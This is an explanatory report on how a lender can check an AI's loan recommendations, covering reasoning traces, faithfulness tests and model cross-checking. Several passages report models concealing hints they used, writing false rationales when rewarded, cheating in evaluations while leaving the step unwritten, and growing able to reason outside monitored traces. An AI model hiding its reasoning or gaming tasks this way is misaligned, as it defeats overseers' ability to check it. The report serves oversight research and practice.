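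Counterfactual tests also work on a language model that the lender cannot inspect, since they require only sending files and reading answers. The lender could swap the bakery's postcode for one in a richer district. It would also have to change the address on the bank statements and the credit report, because the model could otherwise find the real postcode there. It could then run each version 20 times to allow for chance variation. If the model recommends refusal 17 times with the real postcode and 4 times with the other, the postcode affects its recommendation, even if its stated reasons don't mention it.

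It could calculate Shapley values for whole documents. The bakery's file has four, which makes 16 combinations to test. But a file without a credit report is unusual, and the model may respond to the report's absence.

### What a language model writes about its answer

If the loan officer asks the language model why it recommended refusal, the model writes a rationale with the bakery's file and its own "refuse" as input. It does not look up the earlier calculation, so the rationale is an argument for refusal that may or may not match the cause. It can still help, because anyone can follow it and check its facts, but it is a weak basis for a notice that has to give the actual reason.

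A model writes its reasoning trace before the answer and uses the trace as input when writing the answer, so the trace can affect the result. The next section covers how truthfully the trace reports the cause of that result. Length is also a problem. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, its models may write from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens (pieces of text) of reasoning for one request. An engineer investigating a fault might read a long trace in full, but an officer with thirty files to clear that day won't.

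For the officer, citations and intermediate results are more practical. The system might state that the bakery took $3,100 in April and point to page 4 of the bank statements. Software can confirm that the figure appears on that page, and a spreadsheet can redo any arithmetic. The officer can therefore check the figure without trusting the model's explanation of how it reached its recommendation. However, a system can cite March and April accurately and omit the ten ordinary months, so the officer still needs the whole statement.

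### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google show their customers

According to current developer documentation, none of these three providers offers customers the full reasoning trace, although all three charge for all of it. Customers can get a summary, usually only if they ask for one, and often an encrypted copy of the trace. They cannot read the encrypted copy, but they send it back with the next request so that the model can continue from its earlier reasoning.

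Anthropic's *Thinking*, the documentation for its Claude models, states that no display setting returns the raw reasoning trace. Customers can get a summary written by a different model, but on newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, they have to switch it on. Google also returns only summaries from its Gemini 2.5 and 3 models. Google Cloud's *Thinking* says in one place that business users can see the "full thinking process", but later describes what they see as summarised.

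| Model | Full trace | Summary | Encrypted copy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | No | On request; may require the customer to verify its organisation | Yes, if OpenAI doesn't store the response |
| Anthropic, newer models | No | On request | Yes |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 and 3 | No | On request through the programming interface; on by default in Agent Studio | Often |
| Open-weight model on the deployer's machines | Yes | Only if the deployer makes one | Not needed |

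Summaries can be thin or missing. In OpenAI's sample for developers, the user asks for the capital of France, and the summary says that the question is simple and that a hint of the city's charm might be nice. In *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a reply acknowledged that the older o3 models sometimes returned no summary, particularly when the request let the model use tools. Google's *Gemini thinking* warns developers to handle empty summaries, which can occur when a request needs little reasoning. A lender that requires officers to read the summary before they decide needs a rule for cases where the model doesn't return one.

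A company can also lose some access to a model's reasoning trace when it upgrades to a newer model. Claude Sonnet 3.7 returned its full trace. For the Claude 4 models that followed, Anthropic told the rare customers who needed full traces to contact its sales team, according to an earlier version of its *Extended thinking* documentation.

Open-weight models, whose providers publish the parameters, are the main exception. A company that runs one itself can read and keep the full trace. *What Is Reasoning*, a software developer's account of how traces work, describes those from open-weight models as often long and confusing, so the officer may still not understand them.

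### Why providers withhold traces, and the case for more access

When OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, it explained why it was hiding their raw reasoning traces from customers. Willison (2024) quotes the explanation in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*. OpenAI wanted to monitor the traces for signs of problems such as manipulation of the user, and believed this would work only if it did not train the model to make the traces presentable. It didn't want to show customers the unpolished traces, and it also mentioned competitive advantage. Willison, who builds software on these models, called the decision a big step backwards because developers would pay for reasoning they couldn't examine.

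The competitive worry has grown since then. In distillation, a developer trains a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one, and traces are especially useful training data. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind completed answers, and Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's traces. Davies and Bearman's *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) points out that a trace may also contain dangerous information that the model leaves out of its final answer.

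These are serious reasons not to show traces to everyone, but they are weaker for a supervised bank that has signed a contract and processes a known volume of loan files. The 2025 essay *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* argues that businesses using AI in critical applications should have full traces, partly because outsiders have no tools to check a summary against the original. If the bakery's postcode appeared in the trace but not in the summary, the lender would not know.

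Davies and Bearman propose a narrower arrangement, in which providers would open raw traces to qualified third parties such as embedded evaluators, governments and accredited researchers. Some providers have already shared raw traces under agreed terms with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Their list doesn't include business customers. An outside evaluator could establish how reliable a model's traces and summaries generally are, but the lender would still have only a summary of the model's reasoning about the bakery.

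### What a deployer can require

The lender can use its contract to get some of what the software doesn't show. It can ask for advance notice of model changes, help with legally required explanations by a fixed deadline, and permission to run altered files as tests. If a software firm connects the lender to the provider, the lender can ask that firm to disclose, in confidence, the instructions it adds to each request. The lender could also ask for an independent auditor to see the raw trace in a dispute, but a small lender is unlikely to get this from a large provider and should plan to do without it.

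The company has more control over the form of the output. OpenAI advises developers to give its reasoning models an "explicit output contract", a precise description of what the answer must contain. A lender can require the same four entries for every reason the model gives. For the bakery, one completed set might look like this:

| Entry | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Claim | Cash flow would not have covered the new loan repayments in March or April. |
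| Evidence | Bank statements, pages 3 and 4: takings of $2,400 in March and $3,100 in April. |
| Rule applied | Lending policy, section 4.2: cash flow must cover repayments in each of the last 12 months. |
| Uncertainty | The file does not explain the fall. The other ten months are steady. Evidence of a temporary closure could change the recommendation. |

Software can reject the output if an entry is blank, the figures aren't on the cited pages, or section 4.2 doesn't exist. The officer can then concentrate on whether the rule suits the case, and can use the last entry to decide what to ask the owner. To keep that entry from becoming boilerplate, the lender can require that it list a specific missing fact or document.

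Asking a model for the evidence and policy rule that support its recommendation is safer than asking for "your full thought process", and it gives the officer something to check. Anthropic warns that several of its models may refuse to reproduce their internal reasoning in the answer, and this safeguard could also block a lender's innocent request.

The lender can check whether postcodes affected any recommendations, despite the stated reasons, by rerunning a sample of refused files each month with only the postcodes changed.

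## Does a model's written reasoning show how it reached its answer?

The lender can find out whether the bakery's postcode mattered by rerunning the file with a different postcode. Reading the model's reasoning trace would be quicker, if the trace showed what really caused the recommendation. Researchers' tests suggest that traces do this better for some problems than others. If a model can't solve a problem without writing out steps, its trace usually contains much of the reasoning it used. But the trace often leaves out a simple factor that changes the answer, such as a postcode.

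### Planting a reason and looking for it

Nobody can yet read a model's actual reasons from its parameters and compare them with the trace, so researchers supply a reason themselves. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to one of the answers. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the trace mentions the hint. A lender could run the same test by copying the bakery's file and adding a note that the branch manager expects a refusal.

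The method comes from Turpin and colleagues' *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one test, "A" was the correct answer to every sample question that came before the real one. The models then chose A more often, even when it was wrong, and wrote step-by-step arguments for A that didn't mention the pattern.

Those models reasoned in writing only because the prompt told them to. Providers now train models to do it, but when Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two such models in April 2025, their written reasoning usually did not mention the hints they had used. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned them 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026).

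The Anthropic researchers also rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models often wrote false arguments for those answers and didn't mention using the hints. False arguments are easier for a lender to catch than omissions. An officer with the bank statements will notice if the trace cites a cash shortfall that never happened. But if the shortfall is real and the trace leaves out that the model also used the postcode, checking the statements won't reveal the omission.

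According to Exame, Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava argued in July 2026 that a hint can shape the written steps even if the trace never names it. The rates above therefore don't mean that three-quarters of Claude's traces were made up. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures. If researchers edit a trace and the final answer changes, for example, that would show that the model was using what it wrote.

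In the bakery's case, the manager's note might lead the model to focus on March and April. The trace would then accurately show how two bad months led to a refusal, but it wouldn't show the officer why the model gave those months so much weight. A refusal notice has to state the actual reason, so an accurate account of the steps would not be enough. The hint test is crude, but it comes closer to showing what the lender needs to know.

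The hints in these tests also took no work to follow. Emmons and colleagues tried hints that were useful only after some calculation, and the models wrote the calculation out. In *Where does hint following and concealment arise*, Dhoot reports the same effect in eleven models.

### Why hard problems force a model to write

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) attribute this effect to how language models work. The paper's contributors include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and it remains the fullest case for reading models' reasoning traces.

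Nearly all leading models use a design called the Transformer, which chooses each piece of text by passing information through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer can build on the results of earlier layers but can't use those of later ones. If a calculation needs more successive steps than the stack has room for, the model can't finish it in one pass. It has to write down an intermediate result, which then enters the first layer as input for the next piece of text. The model therefore uses its written reasoning as a person uses paper for long division.

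Korbak and colleagues conclude that when a task is hard enough, a Transformer must use its written reasoning as working memory, and that people can normally understand that reasoning. The Transformer's design supports only the first claim. People can follow the reasoning because models learn from human text and tend to use words in their ordinary meanings, but further training could weaken that tendency.

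Models also tend to write out their reasoning when they don't have to. This is less dependable, but it has already exposed bad behaviour. Reasoning traces have included "Let's hack" before a model exploited a flaw in a task, and a statement that a model was transferring money because a website had told it to. An officer who found a similar statement in a loan file could act on it without first settling whether written reasoning is faithful in general.

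Another reason to take traces seriously is that providers generally reward a reasoning model for its final answer, not for how its trace reads, so training puts less pressure on the trace to look good. That advantage shrinks if a provider starts grading the traces. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, recommends avoiding training traces to "look nice" where possible. It also does not recommend publishing traces, because this would give developers a motive to tidy them up.

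The working-memory argument is less useful to a lender because it depends on how long a calculation is, regardless of its consequences. Korbak and colleagues had in mind severe harms such as sabotage, which probably take planning, but an unlawful credit decision may take none. A model may well write down its steps when it compares twelve months of cash flow with the repayments on an $80,000 loan. Marking down an applicant because of their postcode takes about one step, so the model might not write it down.

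### Reading the trace compared with watching the actions

A model's written reasoning can omit some causes of its answer and still alert a reader to a problem. Researchers therefore also measure monitorability, which is how well an observer can predict or detect properties of a model's behaviour by reading its reasoning and actions. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models for monitorability before release. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) lists financial services among the high-stakes settings where AI agents may work.

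In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* introduced a set of tests for this. The monitor is itself a language model. Researchers compare how well it detects problems when it reads the trace and when it sees only actions and outputs. The accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, uses three kinds of test, each of which has an equivalent in lending:

- Intervention: the researchers change something in the input, and the monitor has to tell whether the change affected the answer. A lender would change the postcode.
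- Process: the task has several known routes to a solution, and the monitor has to identify the one the model took. The model might have refused the bakery on cash flow or on its credit report.
- Outcome property: the monitor has to tell whether the result has a particular feature, such as a broken rule.

The score in *Monitoring Monitorability* is the share of problems that the monitor detects multiplied by the share of harmless cases that it clears. A monitor that detects 90% of the problems and clears 80% of the harmless cases scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears no harmless cases.

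In practical settings, monitors that read reasoning traces did better than monitors that saw only actions, and the leading models of the time were generally, though not perfectly, monitorable. Longer traces were typically easier to monitor. OpenAI also found that a smaller model with a long trace can sometimes match a stronger model with a short one, according to the Russian business outlet Инк. The smaller model is easier to check but uses more computing power. A lender with a few hundred loan files a month might accept the extra computing, while a company that handles millions of requests has a strong reason to prefer short traces.

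More text doesn't always help the monitor. In a simulated security exercise that Exame describes, a monitor missed 19% of violations when it read only the record of actions and 51% when it also read the full trace. OpenAI, which published the result, didn't give the number of cases or explain why the monitor missed more with the trace, so the figures may not apply elsewhere. The trace may have made an action that the monitor should have questioned seem justified. A fluent trace may mislead loan officers in the same way.

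### Traces became less informative in 2026

The more easily a model can control what its reasoning trace contains, the weaker a clean trace is as evidence. OpenAI's March 2026 paper *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reports reassuring results. OpenAI tested 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks, each pairing a question from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the trace, such as avoiding a certain word or writing only in lowercase letters. The models followed the instruction in between 0.1% and 15.4% of their traces. They often wrote in the trace that they were breaking the instruction, then continued to break it.

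Models had less control over their written reasoning the longer they reasoned. Further training also reduced control, cutting one small open-weight model's score by more than a factor of ten. OpenAI acknowledged that it didn't know why control was so low or whether it would stay low, and that following style instructions is only a stand-in for the ability that matters.

By September, control had risen sharply. When reasoning traces ran to between 750 and 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking obeyed such instructions in only 1.7% of cases, while GPT-5.6 Sol managed 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra reached 60.9%. These figures come from OpenAI's system card, the safety report it publishes with a model, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* states that the model is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol.

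OpenAI attributes the decline in Astra's monitorability to the model's greater intelligence. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that the drop is too steep for intelligence alone to explain. One suspected cause is recurrent depth, a design in which information passes through some layers more than once, so the model can complete more steps before it has to write anything. OpenAI uses a little recurrent depth in Astra and believes its effect on monitorability is small, but outsiders can't check this. The cause matters to customers because a provider can more easily reverse a design choice than make its model less intelligent.

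A model's written reasoning, or trace, can become less useful even when the model has no motive to hide anything. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) describes models that researchers trained on mathematical reasoning rewritten in the style of different personas. Monitors learned less from these models' traces, although nobody had told the models to conceal anything. The loss was smaller on longer tasks, and prompts that asked for transparency reversed some of it in several settings. Such prompts may not work on every model, since OpenAI found that asking GPT-6 Astra to be more monitorable made no apparent difference. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that its newest model evades trace monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests.

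Models are also getting better at reasoning without writing. In November, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) studied this ability at OpenAI in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* They found that it improves as the underlying model gets better at predicting text, and that some design changes improve it further. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over its trace. They call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expect traces to become less useful for monitoring as models grow more intelligent. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence on the link between text prediction and unwritten reasoning, and wants every leading developer to publish this relationship for its own models.

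AISI tested how well models solve mathematics problems without writing any working, rating each problem by how long a strong competition student would need. GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, while no earlier model in the tests had got past about 6 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. An earlier AISI estimate for the same model came with a warning that it might be too high, because the model could have seen some of the problems in training. If the ability carries over to reading accounts, which these tests didn't measure, a model could assess a simple loan file and leave almost none of its reasoning in the trace.

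### What the AI Security Institute found

AISI had expected some of this. *Loss of Oversight*, its May 2026 report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drew on interviews with 25 experts from AI developers, government, non-profits and universities. It concluded that the foundations of current oversight would probably erode unless someone intervened. AISI's summary of the report, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, counts more than twenty ways this could happen. The experts disagreed about whether models that reason entirely in their internal state will replace those that reason in text. If they did, reviewers would have no written reasoning to check.

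By December, AISI had test results showing that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, according to its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The technical report behind it, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI anticipated. Monitoring still works best when bad behaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, according to 凤凰网科技.

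AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* is closer to the problem faced by companies that deploy models, because nobody had asked the models to misbehave. The models had to find a hidden string of characters in a simulated computer system without breaking certain rules. Every model in the analysis tried to cheat at least some of the time, for instance by searching the internet for the solution.

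The traces often contained no reasoning about the cheating. Claude Opus 4.7, which varies how much it writes at each step, rarely wrote anything for the step that broke the rules. In other traces, the model wrote about whether an action would be cheating, then took it anyway. Asking the models afterwards was no more reliable, since they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. AISI, a government institute, had to leave GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of this analysis because it lacked full access to their traces, and a small lender is unlikely to get better access.

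Researchers are also trying to train models to write more informative traces. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) says such training should improve even the least informative traces, preserve the model's useful abilities, and avoid teaching the model to manipulate its trace. The paper acknowledges that no training objective can guarantee the model won't learn to do this.

### Looking inside the model

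If the trace omits the postcode, researchers may still be able to detect the postcode's influence in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while working on the file. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers represent. In January the Frontier Model Forum judged that developers could not yet learn as much from interpretability methods as from traces.

Developers already probe models' internal activations as one of several checks, according to AISI. But in May the institute judged that emerging oversight methods were too immature to make up for what current ones are likely to lose. OpenAI is investigating activation-based monitors as an alternative to reading reasoning traces, according to the GPT-6 Astra system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*.

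Companies that deploy a model benefit from this work mostly indirectly, because only someone with access to the model's internals can examine its activations. A lender that runs an open-weight model has that access but would need specialists to use it. Someone would still have to test whether the specialists' interpretation of the activations accurately describes how the model reached its answer.

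### A valid argument can hide the real cause

The officer handling the bakery's file may want to know whether it justifies a refusal, or why the model recommended one. The model's written reasoning can help with both questions, but only the second requires that the reasoning reflect how the model actually reached its recommendation.

Suppose the trace contains the argument that lending policy requires cash flow to cover repayments in each of the last 12 months, that the bakery's cash flow fell short in March and April, and that the lender should therefore refuse the loan. The officer can look up the policy, check the two figures and confirm that the conclusion follows. If all three hold, the argument is valid regardless of how the model reached its answer, just as a proof can be correct even if the mathematician first guessed the result. The officer can also reject the argument on its merits,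 because the shortfall happened when the owner closed the shop to replace the ovens.

None of this shows that cash flow caused the model's recommendation. The model might recommend approval for a bakery that had the same two bad months but is in a richer district, and write an equally sensible argument about temporary closures. Both arguments would pass the officer's check. Someone would notice the unfairness only by comparing the two files, or by rerunning one with the other's postcode.

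Reading traces is a good way to discover such a problem somewhere in the portfolio, but it can't reliably rule the problem out for a single applicant. Suppose the postcode was the deciding factor in 100 of the lender's last 1,000 refusals, and the traces mentioned it in 25% of those cases, the rate at which Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned hints. Officers who read all 1,000 traces would find 25 cases, easily enough to start an investigation. But the postcode would also have decided 75 of the 975 refusals whose traces didn't mention it. For a given applicant, a trace that didn't mention the postcode would lower the chance that it decided the refusal only from 10% to 7.7%.

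Most lenders will have only a summary of the model's reasoning, which can omit a cause that the full reasoning trace mentions. If the summaries dropped one mention in five, the officers would find 20 cases instead of 25, and they couldn't tell whether a missing cause had been left out of the trace or only out of the summary.

The lender can rely less on the model's written reasoning if the loan officer makes the decision. An officer who assesses the bakery's application independently and refuses it over cash flow can truthfully give that reason in the notice. The officer can't do so after only confirming the model's recommendation, because the actual reason for the refusal is then whatever led the model to recommend it.

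A lender should ask the provider how informative a new model's reasoning traces are before adopting it, because an upgrade can make them less informative. Davies and Bearman propose that developers disclose four indicators: how natural the traces are, how faithful they are, how well monitors detect problems, and how much the traces add to that detection. Their audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none covers all four.

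The lender can get some of the missing evidence by running its own hint test. It could take 50 old files that the model recommended approving, add the note about the branch manager to a copy of each, and run both versions several times to allow for chance. If the note turns 20 approvals into refusals and only 6 of those 20 summaries mention it, officers who rely on the summaries would miss its influence in the other 14.

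## Does checking one model against another catch errors?

A second model catches some of the first model's errors, but fewer than one would expect from their separate error rates, because the two tend to fail on the same cases and often give the same wrong answer. Cross-checking requires only the models' answers, so a lender can do it even without access to their reasoning. The number of errors it catches depends mostly on how differently the two models fail, which the lender can measure on old files.

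### Ways to use a second model

In the simplest arrangement, the lender's software sends the bakery's file to three models in parallel, so that no model sees another's recommendation, and takes whichever recommendation gets at least two votes. The software can also ask one model the same question several times and take the most common answer. This removes some errors that arise by chance, but not a mistake the model makes on every run.

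Another option is to have one model write a draft recommendation and a second review it. The reviewer also gets the bakery's file, and might object that the draft ignores ten steady months. One of the models then revises the draft. Unlike a vote, a review can identify a specific fault, but the draft can also sway the reviewer. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which showing a judging model an earlier score moved its own score closer to that one. Telling the model to disregard the earlier score didn't remove the effect. The lender can reduce this influence by showing the reviewer the draft's evidence without its conclusion.

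In a debate, two models defend opposite sides before a judge, or read each other's answers and revise their own over several rounds. The studies that Pavlíček and colleagues review are mostly discouraging. Most of the benefit that earlier researchers had credited to debate came from taking a majority vote on the models' initial answers, and longer debates often lowered accuracy. Sometimes a model changed a correct answer to match a wrong consensus.

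For high-stakes decisions, the most useful arrangement is probably referral, in which two models answer separately and the software clears the case if they agree and sends it to a person if they don't. The second model doesn't have to be better than the first, because it is used only to identify cases that a person should review. Referral does depend on that person being able to settle the case, which the next section discusses.

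### Microsoft's Critique and Council

In March 2026 Microsoft added two such arrangements to Researcher, the part of its Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant that gathers material and writes reports. One of them, Critique, separates writing from evaluation and combines models from companies including Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the Microsoft blog post *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026). OpenAI's ChatGPT drafts the report and Anthropic's Claude reviews it, according to Constellation Research's *Microsoft 365 Copilot’s Researcher agent goes multi-model* (2026). Critique runs by default when the user lets the software choose the model.

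The other arrangement, Council, gives two models the same task and shows their answers side by side. A third model then judges both answers (Hodge, 2026, *Microsoft Adds Multi-Model AI to Copilot Researcher*).

Microsoft tested Critique on DRACO, a benchmark of 100 complex research tasks in ten fields. According to Office Watch's *Microsoft Copilot Researcher Gets a Two-Brain Upgrade*, Critique scored 13.88% higher than Perplexity Deep Research, a rival product that scored highest in the paper introducing the benchmark. Office Watch reported gains of 3.33 points for breadth and depth of analysis, 3.04 for presentation and 2.58 for factual accuracy.

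Comparing Researcher with Perplexity does not show how much the second model helps, because the two products may also differ in their main model, search tools and instructions, any of which could have produced the gain. To measure what the reviewer adds, Microsoft would have to run Researcher on the same 100 tasks with one model alone, with that model reviewing its own draft, and with a different model reviewing it. The self-review test matters because a second pass uses more computing, which might improve the report whichever model does the review.

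In its product roadmap, Microsoft (2026) promotes Council as a way to see where models agree and conflict, so that users can make high-stakes decisions with greater confidence. Seeing the conflicts is clearly useful, but the confidence users should take from agreement depends on how often the models are wrong in the same cases.

### The arithmetic of shared errors

Suppose an insurer has 10,000 claims, each with four possible outcomes: pay in full, pay part, refuse, or investigate for fraud. Two models each choose the wrong outcome for 10% of the claims. The insurer's software accepts the models' choice when they agree and sends the claim to a person when they don't.

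If the models err independently, both are right on 81% of the claims (0.9 × 0.9), or 8,100, and both are wrong on 1%, or 100. If their errors are also spread evenly over the three wrong outcomes, they give the same wrong answer on a third of those 100, or about 33. The software therefore clears 8,133 claims, and only 33 of them are wrong.

Real models' errors are correlated. Let p be the error rate of each model and ρ the error correlation, which runs from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 when the models always fail together. The share of cases on which both err is

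p² + ρ × p(1 − p)

With p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, that comes to 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 550 claims. Suppose the models then choose the same wrong outcome 60% of the time, an average from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). The other inputs are illustrative.

| | Independent errors | Error correlation 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both models right | 8,100 | 8,550 |
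| One right, one wrong | 1,800 | 900 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 67 | 220 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 33 | 330 |
| Claims cleared | 8,133 | 8,880 |
| Errors among cleared claims | 33 (0.4%) | 330 (3.7%) |
| Claims sent to a person | 1,867 | 1,120 |

The check still helps, because one model alone would have let through 1,000 errors and the pair lets through 330. But 330 is ten times as many as the insurer would expect if it assumed the models' errors were independent. The agreement rate could also mislead a manager. It rises from 81% to 89% when the errors are correlated, so the models look more dependable and staff have fewer files to review, even though more errors get through.

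Cross-checking catches fewer errors when a loan decision has only two outcomes, because if both models are wrong about whether to approve the bakery, they must give the same wrong answer. With the same error rate and correlation, the software would clear 9,100 of 10,000 files, and 550 of those (6.0%) would be errors.

### Programs that fail together

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program from one specification, and the versions vote on each output. The method can work very well if the versions fail independently. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether versions do fail independently.

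*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes Knight and Leveson's experiment and repeats it with AI. Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students did not communicate. Each version had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random inputs. The versions failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Later analysis traced most of the joint failures to a few kinds of mistake, chiefly in the geometry.

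Ron and colleagues gave the same specification to coding agents, which are AI systems that write and test software. They tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. On 429 of the million inputs, two or more of these programs failed. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on about 115 inputs.

One misunderstanding caused much of this. The specification requires programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but when the points lie almost in a line, a much smaller circle can contain them. Changing the agent did not reliably prevent the mistake. In 87 of the 158 pairs of failing programs from different agents, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

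Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. The median was zero in both cases because more than half of the individual programs never failed, so the gain came mainly from outvoting the occasional very bad program. The worst single program failed on 10,469 inputs and the worst group of three on 419. A lender could expect a vote among models to work similarly, protecting against one model that goes badly wrong but not against a misreading of lending policy that most of the models share.

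### How often language models make the same mistake

The 60% in the insurance example comes from a test of 71 language models on 14,042 four-option exam questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while random choices among the wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. Some of that excess is expected because exam questions usually have one wrong option that is more tempting than the others, but the insurer's software clears the claim whatever the reason for the match.

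Kim and colleagues also analysed 349 models on a harder set of questions, most of them with ten options. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. In both sets, models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Better models may therefore not be better checks on each other.

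Models from different companies can also make the same mistakes. Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two models. A lender that used one to check the other would in effect get no independent second opinion.

Shared errors can also lead several companies to wrongly reject the same person. Kim and colleagues simulated employers that each ranked the same applicants with a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the employers had ranked applicants at random, the figure would have been about 0.3% (0.75²⁰). Some of that difference is legitimate, because an unsuitable applicant should do badly everywhere. But if one model misjudges an applicant,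 the next employer's model is more likely to misjudge them too.

#### A vote that did worse than the best model

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, October 2026) tested voting directly by putting 305 four-option legal questions to 15 models. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905, while a majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but a vote can't identify which one.

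This comparison puts voting at a disadvantage, because the weakest model scored only 0.577 and its vote counted as much as Gemini's. The vote still beat 11 of the 15 models. A firm that didn't know which model was best could therefore have gained from a vote, but a firm that had tested the models on its own legal questions would have done better to use the best one alone.

Some of the models' shared mistakes came from the questions. Several of the hardest questions were about a document that the models had not received. Similarly, a loan file with a missing page can mislead every model that reads it.

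#### A checker from another family

Companies often assume that a model from another developer will judge independently. Pavlíček and colleagues tested that assumption in November 2026 with 300 claims that professional fact-checkers had already examined. For each claim, every model read the same passages and could not search for more.

Researchers compared a single model acting as judge with a panel they called a Tribunal. In the Tribunal, two models propose quotations for or against the claim, and ordinary software checks that the quotations exist. An auditor model then decides what each quotation shows, without seeing the proposers' interpretation. Fixed rules produce a verdict from the accepted quotations, or an abstention if none are accepted.

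The researchers expected an auditor from Google's Gemma family to share fewer errors with a Qwen judge than a Qwen auditor would. Among claims that the Qwen judge got wrong and on which the Tribunal reached a verdict, the Tribunal was also wrong on 32 of 59 (54%) with the Gemma auditor and 24 of 52 (46%) with the Qwen auditor. The difference could easily be due to chance, but it gives no sign that using a different model family made the auditor's errors more independent of the judge's.

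The reason seems to be that the larger Qwen model and the Gemma model behave alike. When each acted as sole judge, there were 124 claims that both got wrong, and they gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them. Both often answered that the evidence was insufficient when the fact-checkers had reached a verdict. On a measure of shared error that adjusts for each model's accuracy, this pair scored 0.78, compared with 0.52 for two Qwen models of different sizes.

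The largest gain came when the small, decisive Qwen model audited the proposals of the larger, cautious model. The Tribunal's verdicts raised the larger model's score by 10 percentage points, to 186 correct out of 300 claims, but the small model also got 186 right as the sole judge. The study used fairly small models with their written reasoning switched off, so we can infer little from its scores about the best commercial systems. It does show that models bought from two different developers can have the same pattern of errors.

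#### Forecasts

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old models, on 568 yes-or-no questions about future events. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. Spiro puts the usual figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3 and concludes that the three models amount to a single forecaster with some noise.

That conclusion is probably too strong. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so two models' errors on the same question both subtract the same outcome. Two forecasters who know nothing and always forecast close to 50% are both about 50 points too low when the event happens and about 50 points too high when it doesn't. Their errors are almost perfectly correlated even if neither has influenced the other. The 0.77 is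 consistent with shared blind spots, but it can't be put into the insurer's formula, which uses only whether each model was right or wrong.

### Where combining models helped

Other studies have found modest gains. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write programs for 224 problems in five programming languages. After they discarded programs that failed basic tests, a vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91. That removed about a quarter of the failures, but it was only 44% of the improvement possible if the programs' errors had been independent.

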